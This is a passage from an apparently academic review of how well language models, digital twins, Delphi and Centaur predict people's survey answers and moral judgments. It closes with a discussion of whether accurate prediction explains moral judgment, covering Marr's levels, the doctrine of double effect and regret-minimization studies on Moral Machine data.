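$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3}$$

The table applies both calculations to the accuracies in the rewritten version.

| Predictor and its information about the person | Raw accuracy | Divided by retest consistency | Share of gap closed |
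|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no information | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5, other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 is 76% as accurate as the participants' own retest. The crowd baseline reaches 75%, so demographics closed only 5% of the gap between that baseline and the retest. With the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 reaches 92%, which makes the simulation look nearly complete, but the last column shows that a third of the gap remains. That column still slightly overstates the model's success, because a single earlier answer is not the best possible predictor of a person's next one.

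The richer descriptions still helped substantially. Much of their contribution seems to be factual, since a bullet-point summary of the interview worked almost as well as the transcript (68.7%). A random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1%, about three-quarters of the interview's improvement over the crowd baseline. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

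In the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, interviews predicted people's survey answers better than their other questionnaire answers did. In the 2026 version, the two predicted equally well. The newer model may be one reason, but the test also changed. In 2024, the researchers hid all of a person's answers in the same category as the target question, while in 2026 they hid only the answers to the questions they were asking. Survey answers did better on the attitude questions, and interviews did better on topics such as work and religion. Asking someone about other moral cases may therefore be more useful for predicting their moral judgments than asking for their life story.

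The 177 questions cover many subjects, so the overall accuracy is not a score for moral judgment. Accuracy varies widely by question. With the older GPT-4o, it was 43% on whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, and 75% on whether public schools may require prayer. Dividing by people's retest consistency raises these figures to 65% and 91%, which implies that their consistency was about 66% on the first question and 82% on the second. But if three-quarters of the participants agreed on school prayer, a predictor that always gave the majority answer would also be right 75% of the time.

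Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The same people, new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one real person. They built the twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

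In an earlier test by the dataset's creators, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after dividing by the participants' retest consistency. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed a test of this kind, the crowd baseline did better than the simulations. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The twins answered the same questions as the people they represented. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

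The researchers defined accuracy as one minus the average error, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
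| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did (the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant). They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. For comparison, people's own ratings of sacrificial dilemmas a week apart correlated at 0.66 in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*

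Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Ana rates shoplifting −4, a white lie −1 and giving to charity +3, while Ben rates them −3, +1 and +4. A program that answers −3, 0 and +3 for both has a correlation above 0.99 with each person's ratings. But its answers don't reflect any difference between Ana and Ben, such as that Ben approves of white lies and Ana doesn't. A correlation across people for each question would show this, because the program gives everyone the same answers.

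The type of correlation can't explain the whole difference, because the rewritten version by Park and colleagues also shows a clear gain in raw accuracy. They used a newer model and predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues mostly asked about subjects that the 500 questions had not covered. Running Opus 5.5 on the 164 outcomes would help show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the choice of questions. For moral judgment, the result would matter most to a researcher who wants to use someone's views on theft and lying to predict their view of a case unlike either.

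### Stereotypes

A persona can reproduce a difference between groups and still misrepresent many of the people in them. In a hypothetical example, 60% of religious people and 40% of non-religious people think assisted dying is wrong, and the two groups are equally large. A persona that always gives its group's majority view is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a crowd baseline. It correctly shows that religious people are more likely to object, but it exaggerates the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100. It is also wrong about the 40% of people in each group who disagree with their group's majority.

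Predicting percentages would correct the size of the gap between groups. If 60% of religious people object and a model gave each of them a 60% chance of objecting, it would describe the group accurately but wouldn't predict which of them object. Adding age or education would only create smaller groups with the same problem.

Peng and colleagues found that their twins relied on stereotypes and didn't distinguish enough between individuals. Park and colleagues repeated these checks with Opus 5.5. A rich description of a person moved the model's answers away from its default and closer to the person's own. With only demographic facts, its answers matched those it gave with no personal information 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%.

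Participants had also written a short paragraph about themselves. When the simulation was based on that paragraph, its answers were 15.6 percentage points closer to what demographics alone would predict than to what the person said. But when it was based on the interview and survey answers, its answers were 3.6 points closer to what the person said than to the demographic prediction.

Stereotyping also makes opinions seem more closely related than they are. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 in the real answers, 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Ma and Powell found something similar when they gave GPT-4o one opinion and asked it to predict another. The human correlations between pairs of statements ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, but many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or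 1. The model usually got the direction right, and its correlations tracked the human ones (r = 0.80), but it underestimated how many people hold unusual combinations of views. A simulated survey about abortion and the death penalty could therefore show two distinct camps when many people in the real population belong to neither.

### Does training beat a simpler model?

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model, on participants' answers and tested it on held-out participants. Given each held-out person's interview and survey answers, the model was right 75.2% of the time, which closes 79% of the gap between the crowd baseline and people's own consistency. When trained and tested with only demographics, it was right 62.2% of the time, only three points above the crowd baseline. This result is a useful estimate of what demographics contribute, because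 the model had learned from other participants how common each answer was.

The researchers also trained boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. With only the survey answers, the trees reached 72.6% and Opus 5.5 reached 69.3%. Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% when it also had the interviews. The fine-tuned Qwen model beat the trees by 2.6 points, but it used the interviews, which the trees didn't have, so it's unclear how much of its lead came from being a language model.

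Simpler models can be hard to beat on moral choices too. Keswani and colleagues found that GPT-2 fine-tuned on all participants' choices about kidney allocation made more errors than small neural networks each trained on one person's choices. The test used new choices by people whose earlier choices were in the training data, so it does not show how well a fine-tuned model would predict the moral choices of people it was not trained on.

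A language model has an advantage on questions that nobody has answered yet. To predict a person's answer to a survey question, Park and colleagues' decision trees needed other people's answers to it, whereas Opus 5.5 needed only the wording of the question and a description of the person. The case for using a language model is therefore strongest for new moral scenarios, although its accuracy about individuals is also least certain there.

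Predicting what people say is also easier than predicting what they do. Participants in the same study played five games for real money, including one in which they could share a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice in each game for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. Opus 5.5's error was 0.27 when given participants' demographics and 0.29 when given their interview and survey answers. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, so there was some room for improvement. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The fine-tuned model lowered the error to 0.24 by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

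## Did Delphi and Centaur do what was claimed for them?

Delphi is a language model trained on moral judgments. The Delphi paper reported that people accepted more than nine in ten of the model's answers, but when Delphi went online, the public quickly found questions that it answered terribly. Centaur is a language model trained on psychology experiments. The Centaur paper claimed that the model could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. Its one test on moral choices shows that Centaur beats the model it was built from, but does not show whether it beats a simple choice model.

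### Delphi and its 92%

Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021. A user typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a brief verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude". It could also pick the more acceptable of two acts. They built it by fine-tuning a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples they assembled from existing datasets of moral judgments by crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online).

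In the first paper, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* (2021), Jiang and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 92.1% for Delphi, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020. They also stressed that Delphi's answers took account of context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong.

Human raters accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers as correct. Accepting an answer is easier than giving the same answer unprompted, since someone who would have called an act "rude" might also accept "it's wrong". A single verdict also can't show that people disagree, so this figure doesn't measure how well Delphi predicts the spread of opinion or any individual's judgment.

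The comparison with GPT-3 favours Delphi, because GPT-3 received no examples of the task. Some of the forty-point gap may therefore come from GPT-3 not being shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi's test cases also came from the same datasets as its training cases, so its score indicates how well it handled new questions similar to those it was trained on.

### What the public found

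Visitors to the Ask Delphi website soon asked it unfamiliar kinds of questions. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. People shared the worst answers they could find, so these examples don't show how often Delphi was wrong. But they count against Delphi as a predictor, because very few crowdworkers would have given those answers.

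Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised a different objection, first in a response to the Delphi paper and then in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argued that a system trained on some people's opinions should not issue verdicts on what is right. They said that combining crowdworkers' opinions does not give the result moral authority, and that nobody is clearly accountable for the system's verdicts.

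This objection would apply even if Delphi predicted crowdworkers perfectly. Delphi produced sentences like "This is wrong", which can't be tested against crowdworkers' answers the way "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong" can. The website's name presented Delphi as an oracle to consult, which made it more natural to read its answers as moral verdicts rather than predictions.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying whether machines can learn people's moral judgments, and that nobody should use it for advice. They added a warning to the website, strengthened the system against racist and sexist statements, and renamed the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* The warning and new title narrowed their claim to something closer to what they had tested. The changes to the system are harder to assess, since fixing the kinds of error users reported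 doesn't show how many other kinds remain.

A journal version of the Delphi paper followed in 2025. As Schröder and colleagues summarise it, Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and adjusted to subtle differences in context, but inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly. That might stop a model from approving of genocide, but it would not necessarily improve predictions of what people think, because people's judgments often depart from any single theory.

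### Centaur's training and claims

Centaur's developers aimed to predict human choices of every kind, not only moral ones. They built a dataset called Psych-101 by collecting data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewriting each participant's session as text. In a typical transcript, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns.

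They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available model, by low-rank adaptation, the same method as in the kidney study. This added parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's. Training scored only the model's predictions of what participants chose, so the model did not learn to reproduce the instructions. It took about five days on a single processor.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) claimed that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". Helmholtz Munich's press release, *AI That Thinks Like Us*, went further, quoting lead researcher Marcel Binz as saying that the tool predicts behaviour "in any situation described in natural language". Most situations in life lack the fixed instructions and short list of possible responses that an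 experiment has. The supplement to the team's 2024 preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, was more cautious, limiting Centaur's scope to psychology experiments and leaving real-world applications to future research.

### How well it predicted choices

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of cognitive models (formulas psychologists developed for particular tasks). A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would have a log loss of 0.44. The equivalent probabilities are 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.

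Binz and colleagues say that Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The preprint's table groups the experiments into forty types of task and shows two exceptions, a grammar task and a slot-machine task called the horizon task. The table lists no cognitive model for eight of the types.

Some of the cognitive models were also weak baselines. In one task, participants decided whether to plant a tree in a garden or reject it. The cognitive model's log loss in the preprint was 0.91, worse than the 0.69 that a program would score by always giving each option a 50% chance. Centaur's score of 0.38 is good in its own right, but much of its large lead over the cognitive model comes from that model's poor performance.

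The researchers tested Centaur on nine experiments that were not in its training data. Three of these differed from the training experiments by increasing amounts.

| Unseen experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step choices with magic carpets | The story; the training data had spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
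| Logic questions from a law school test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur did significantly better than Llama on five of the other six experiments. On the sixth, which required a long series of decisions, the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). So training on many experiments seems to improve predictions for other experiments, though nine is a small sample of the experiments that psychologists could describe in words.

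### The moral test

One of those six experiments was about moral decisions and used data from the Moral Machine. According to the *Nature* paper, none of the six was in the training data "in any shape or form". The press release, however, says the experiments in Psych-101 range "from risk-taking and reward learning to moral dilemmas".

The paper is probably right. None of the forty types of task in the preprint's table has a name that refers to morality. The *Nature* paper says that Psych-101 is largely about learning and decision-making, and lists social psychology and economic games among the subjects the team hopes to add. This matters because, if the press release were right, the Moral Machine test might not involve a new kind of task.

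The *Nature* paper plots the log losses for this test, but the only figures it states are those of a statistical comparison between Centaur and Llama, $t(181388) = -103.54$. Such a large number partly reflects how many choices there were. The number in brackets implies that each model predicted 90,695 choices, about 0.2% of the Moral Machine data. From these figures, one can calculate the size of the improvement in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's $d$:

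$$d = |t|\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 103.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{90{,}695}} \approx 0.49$$

The same calculation gives 0.20 for the main test on new participants and 0.23 for the logic questions, which match the values Binz and colleagues report. Fine-tuning therefore helped more than twice as much on moral choices as on average, even though the training data apparently contained no moral choices.

But this doesn't necessarily mean that Centaur learned anything about morality. Log loss penalises overconfidence heavily, so it would also have improved if training had only made the model's predictions less confident, without making any more of them correct. Centaur could have learned how unpredictable people are from their choices in slot machine and lottery tasks, and carried that over to car dilemmas.

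The results on the thirty reworded moral scenarios fit this explanation. Centaur did no better than Llama on them, and the score was a correlation with average ratings, which doesn't improve just because a model is less confident. But the difference in task format could also explain the results. The Moral Machine requires a choice between two options, like many tasks in Psych-101, while the scenarios require a rating. Reporting Centaur's accuracy on the Moral Machine choices as well as its log loss would help separate these explanations.

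Binz and colleagues report no comparison with a choice model fitted to Moral Machine data, although Kim and colleagues had published such a model in 2018. A fitted model would have an advantage over Centaur because it would have learned from other visitors' answers to similar dilemmas. The comparison would still be useful because it would show how much accuracy researchers would lose by using Centaur instead of collecting moral judgments and fitting a model to them.

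### Bowers and colleagues: implausible behaviour

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, one of the earliest critiques, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues did not test whether Centaur reproduces many of the specific effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. For example, a model can predict most choices in a memory experiment without making the mistakes that show how human memory works.

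University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in critics' own tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady's (2025) news report for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, describes similar criticisms, including that Centaur could recall too many digits and react faster than any human.

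These results count against the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment that can be put into words, since memory tests easily can. They count less against its predictions of response times. Binz and colleagues showed that people tend to take longer over choices where Centaur's prediction is less certain. They did not ask Centaur for reaction times, so their finding could be true even if it gives absurd ones when asked. We also can't infer much about moral judgment from an implausibly good memory, since a participant in a moral experiment can usually reread the scenario.

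### Predicting the next choice or simulating a whole session

Centaur normally predicts each choice from a record of everything the participant has done so far. To replace the participant, it would have to generate the whole session itself, with its own earlier choices in the record instead of the participant's.

A model can predict a participant's next choice well and still fail to simulate the participant. If slot machine 1 pays out more often for fifty rounds and machine 2 does for the next fifty, a participant who switches immediately chooses machine 1 fifty times and then machine 2 fifty times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. Left to play by itself, it would choose the same machine all hundred times, even after the payouts changed.

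Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on three tasks, both at predicting choices and when run by itself. One task was a version of this slot-machine game in which the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. But when the researchers ran it by itself 32 times, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it chose the same machine to the end. Llama adapted more as it should. A standard learning formula, not people, generated the choices both models had to match in this game, so this is only indirect evidence about human behaviour.

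The horizon task is a more direct test, with data from 31 people. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and participants then make either one or six choices of their own. People with six choices left explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but when it played by itself, its choices did not show this extra exploration.

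This conflicts with the *Nature* paper, in which Centaur was also run by itself on the horizon task. It earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored in a similar way. The results may conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round, and two players can earn the same average reward while making good choices at different points in the game. But the teams also disagree about exploration itself, and resolving that would take a direct comparison of their simulations.

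The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. Participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and to notice when the rule changes. A cognitive model was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating behaviour. Centaur kept following old rules, and switched away from correct ones, much more often than people did.

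No one has published the same test for Centaur on moral judgments. In most moral surveys, participants get no feedback after an answer, so a simulation couldn't fail the way it did with the slot machines. It could still produce thirteen plausible answers that don't fit together as one person's views.

### Does Centaur read the task?

Someone's earlier choices can help predict the next one even if we don't know what the choices are about, because some people press the same key repeatedly and others tend to alternate. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated this information from information about the task. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when the record of earlier choices was removed.

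Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further by changing Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had the largest lead over the cognitive models.

| What Centaur read | Result against the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| No instructions, but a full record of each round | Better on all four tasks |
| A false instruction to always answer "J", and the full record | Better on all four tasks |
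| Only the sequence of choices | Better on two of the four tasks |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns. The results for the first two changes are weak evidence for this. A record of the tree-planting task describes each tree, the garden, the choice and the points, so a reader could work out the task without instructions. A good predictor should have ignored the false instruction, because Centaur's job is to predict what participants did, and the record showed that they were plainly not answering "J" every time.

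When Centaur was given only the sequence of choices, with no information about the trees or the points, it still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Since a model can beat them without information about what people were deciding, Centaur's lead in the original tests doesn't prove that it represents the decision.

But Centaur also did significantly better on all four tasks with its original input than with any of the altered ones, so it must have been using some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding suggest that it did better partly because the original input resembled the training data.

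Binz and colleagues' own results also suggest that the record of earlier choices matters a great deal. Centaur exceeded the noise ceiling in two experiments where they could estimate one. They attribute this to patterns across choices, which Centaur picked up but the ceiling does not account for. When Centaur predicted each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models.

Using a person's earlier choices to predict their moral judgments can be legitimate. If a Moral Machine visitor has saved the young in six dilemmas, that is good evidence about what they will choose in the seventh. But a visitor who has clicked on the left-hand picture six times may just have a habit of clicking left. A researcher could test which kind of pattern Centaur relies on by hiding the descriptions of the earlier dilemmas, leaving the clicks, and measuring how much accuracy Centaur loses.

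### The replies, and what is left of the claim

Some critics object that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think, and The New York Times (2025) reports that Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind. On the shortcut tests, the team has been quieter. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* asked them about Liu and Ding's results and had received no answer by the time of publication. (The article also gives Centaur an accuracy of up to 64% across the experiments. In the *Nature* paper, the 64% comes from one test, in which Centaur predicted people's strategies in economic games.)

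The critics do not reject the whole project. Liu and Ding write that their results don't show that the general approach is invalid, and Namazova and colleagues call Centaur a significant step towards predicting behaviour. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the wider programme "is not refuted", but that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

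The claim that Centaur can predict behavior in any experiment was always likely to be false if taken literally. Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof, by van Rooij and others, that no feasible method can learn from observations alone to respond like a human to every possible input. The proof doesn't show how common the failures are or whether they affect experiments anyone wants to run. The card-sorting test and the reworded moral scenarios are more useful because they identify actual failures. The weaker claim, that training on many experiments improves predictions of people's choices in a good number of others, still holds.

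| Claim | Evidence for it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi gives moral verdicts that people accept | Raters accepted up to 92.1% of its answers | The test questions resembled the training data, and the public found serious failures on other questions |
| Delphi can judge what is right | None; agreement with crowdworkers cannot establish this | Jiang and colleagues say that it is not for advice, but its answers read as verdicts |
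| Centaur predicts new participants in familiar experiments | Log loss of 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama | Some cognitive models were weak, and part of the lead comes from patterns in earlier choices |
| Centaur predicts behaviour in any experiment | Significantly better than Llama in eight of nine unseen experiments | A cognitive model beat it on card sorting, and its memory is unlike people's |
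| Centaur can stand in for participants | Binz and colleagues found human-like results when it ran by itself on three tasks | Namazova and colleagues found unhuman behaviour on three tasks, including one of the same ones |
| Centaur predicts moral decisions | Better than Llama on 90,695 Moral Machine choices (d ≈ 0.49) | No reported comparison with a fitted choice model, and no gain over Llama on reworded moral scenarios |

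## Does accurate prediction explain moral judgment?

Critics of Centaur objected that even perfect prediction would not explain how people think. The same objection applies to choice models, even though their weights look like a description of someone's reasoning. Whether the objection is right depends on what an explanation of moral judgment has to include.

### Criteria for an explanation

In the footbridge case, a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save five workers is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people judge pushing him to be wrong, but most accept diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person.

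In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished three standards for a theory of language, and the legal scholar John Mikhail later applied them to moral judgment. A theory has observational adequacy if it gives the same verdicts as people on the cases already recorded. A list that reads "pushing is wrong, diverting is permissible" would meet this standard. Predictive adequacy, which is not one of Chomsky's three, is more demanding because a model must also match people's verdicts on new cases.

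Descriptive adequacy requires a theory to state the principles that generate the verdicts. Mikhail proposes that people represent an action as a plan with a goal, means and side effects, then apply a version of the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a greater good but forbids them as means. Pushing the man uses him as a means of stopping the trolley. Diverting the trolley kills the worker on the side track as a side effect, since it would save the five just as well if that track were empty.

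Explanatory adequacy, in Chomsky's sense, requires an account of how people come to have these principles. Mikhail argues that children get little instruction about the distinction between means and side effects, so they must be born with part of the structure, as Chomsky had argued for grammar. Critics answer that children could learn the distinction by noticing whom adults blame and excuse. This standard is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "explain", since someone who asks why a person gave a verdict would learn much of the answer from a descriptively adequate theory.

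The neuroscientist David Marr instead distinguished three levels at which researchers can describe any system that processes information.

| Marr's level | What it specifies | In the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the system solves | Killing someone as a means of saving others gets the verdict "wrong" |
| Algorithmic | The steps that lead to the verdict | Checking for means before counting lives, counting lives first, or recalling a similar case |
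| Implementational | The physical process that carries out the steps | Activity in particular networks of the brain |

Moral verdicts alone do not reveal the steps that produced them. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sorting a list. Many different procedures can sort a list, and brains, computers or even water pipes can carry them out. With ten possible procedures and ten physical systems that could run each one, a hundred explanations would fit the same behaviour. The computational level, meaning the rule that links cases to verdicts, is uncertain too, because infinitely many rules agree with any finite set of verdicts. For example, "Never kill with your own hands" fits the footbridge and side-track verdicts as well as double effect does.

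Choosing the wrong level can also make a difference in reasoning look like a difference in values. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework that describes moral problems at Marr's computational level by their breadth (how many people and relationships someone takes into account) and their depth (how far ahead someone traces the consequences). Because time is limited, more of one usually means less of the other. Two people who value every life equally could disagree about the footbridge because one considers only the six people present and the other asks what would happen if people had to fear being pushed off bridges. A choice model with an input for pushing would give them different weights, as if they valued different things.

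### Why prediction matters, and where the aims part

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists have focused so heavily on causes that much of the field consists of intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. A flexible theory can fit the chance features of one study's results and then fail on new data. *Putting Psychology to the Test* adds that psychologists rarely find out when they are wrong. A psychologist can misunderstand p-values for an entire career without visible consequences. Predicting new answers would provide some of that feedback. If a theory of trolley judgments fits only the dilemmas its creators had in mind, it probably hasn't identified the principles people use.

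But the model that predicts best isn't always the one that is closest to the truth. The statistician Galit Shmueli made this argument in her 2010 article *To Explain or to Predict?*, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a participant rates the strength of each patient's claim to a kidney, and waiting time has a small real effect $\beta$ on the ratings. A modeller who ignores waiting time adds $\beta^2$ to the average squared error. One who includes it has to estimate its effect from $n$ ratings with noise variance $\sigma^2$, which adds about $\sigma^2/n$. (Waiting time here has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the other features.) Leaving it out therefore gives better predictions when

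$$\beta^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose waiting time affects a participant's ratings with a true weight of $\beta = 0.1$, and the ratings have noise of $\sigma = 1$. With 50 ratings, leaving waiting time out of the model adds 0.01 to the expected squared prediction error, while including it adds 0.02. The model without waiting time would predict better, but it would falsely imply that the participant doesn't care about waiting time. With 200 ratings, including waiting time adds only 0.005, so the model that correctly includes it would also predict better.

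In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against treating a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering the trade-offs between the two. Developers often deliberately make predictive models unrealistic to avoid overfitting, and two equally accurate models can suggest conflicting explanations. Yarkoni and Westfall suggest that in many areas, psychologists may have to choose between complex models that predict well but ignore known facts about the mind and simple models that people can understand but that predict poorly.

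In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed combining explanation and prediction. They sorted research by whether it estimates particular effects or predicts outcomes, and by whether it studies unchanged conditions or what happens after something changes. The examples in this table apply their scheme to kidney allocation.

| | Conditions stay the same | Something changes |
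|---|---|---|
| **Estimating particular effects** | Descriptive: how often do people choose patients who have children? | Explanatory: does adding a child to a patient's description make people more likely to choose that patient? |
| **Predicting outcomes** | Predictive: which patient will this person choose next? | Integrative: which patient will this person choose after learning that the children have another carer? |

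They called for more work of the integrative kind, which requires a model to predict outcomes in changed conditions. A model that has only learned which features accompany which answers may fail at this. If every patient with children in the training data is also young, a model could rely on youth alone and predict those cases perfectly, but be wrong about an older parent.

### Using a neural network to find what a theory missed

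A model that explains nothing by itself can still help researchers improve an explanation. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) showed this with about 15.2 million Moral Machine judgments about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should hit.

The researchers first built a simple choice model that gave a value to each of the twenty character types, with penalties for a group that the car could save only by swerving and for a group that was crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than three thousand parameters on the same information. The choice model predicted better on small samples, but the network overtook it with enough data. The network must therefore have learned something about people's judgments that the choice model left out.

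An obvious way to find the missing part is to look for dilemmas where the choice model's prediction is furthest from people's answers. In a large dataset, this mostly turns up flukes. Let $y$ be the observed share of people who chose one side, $f$ the true share, $g$ the choice model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Then

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

If a hundred people answer a dilemma and the true split is 50–50, the observed share will typically be about five points off. Among ten thousand such dilemmas, around 27 will be off by more than fifteen points by chance, and these will be near the top of any list of the largest gaps between a model's predictions and the observed answers. The network's prediction for a dilemma also draws on answers to similar ones, so one strange result affects it less. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model's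 predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers. This helps if the network's errors are smaller than the noise, which they assumed was true once the network predicted better than the choice model.

The largest gap between the predictions and the raw data came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. The choice model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and the share ranged from 11.3% to 25.5% in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but random variation among 649 independent answers would shift the share by only a percentage point or two, so a recording fault or a group of pranksters is more likely. Agrawal and colleagues were trying to avoid revising their theory to fit answers like this one, which would have made it worse.

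The gaps between the two models were more useful. In one dilemma, the car could continue and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The choice model predicted that 69.9% would kill the person, because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. The network predicted 27.2%, and the actual figure was 30.1%. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the signal or whether the car has to swerve. The researchers added this rule and five similar ones to the choice model, refitted it, and looked for the next gaps. They went through this cycle four times.

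| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts, such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Round 3: combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| Round 4: combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
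| Neural network | 76.8% |

By the end, the readable model was as accurate as the network. Agrawal and colleagues give 80.4% as an upper bound on accuracy, based on a table of how people answered each dilemma. But the table includes the answers it is used to predict, so it is always right about a dilemma that only one person answered, and the true upper bound is probably lower.

The four rounds added only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. That gain might not have justified the work for prediction alone, but the added rules suggested three new effects. Searching through data can turn up patterns that exist only in those data, so the researchers recruited 2,086 new participants and tested all three effects in preregistered experiments.

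The first effect was that when participants chose between a dog and a person, they saved a criminal 11% to 28% less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. The second was that participants were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally when the children were alone than when an adult was with them. The researchers expected four differences here, and three were statistically significant. They also expected no difference in eight comparisons, and found no significant difference in seven of them. The third effect appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading towards a man rather than a woman, or a large person rather than an athlete, participants treated the person in its path almost as if that person were crossing illegally. All the results for this effect were as expected.

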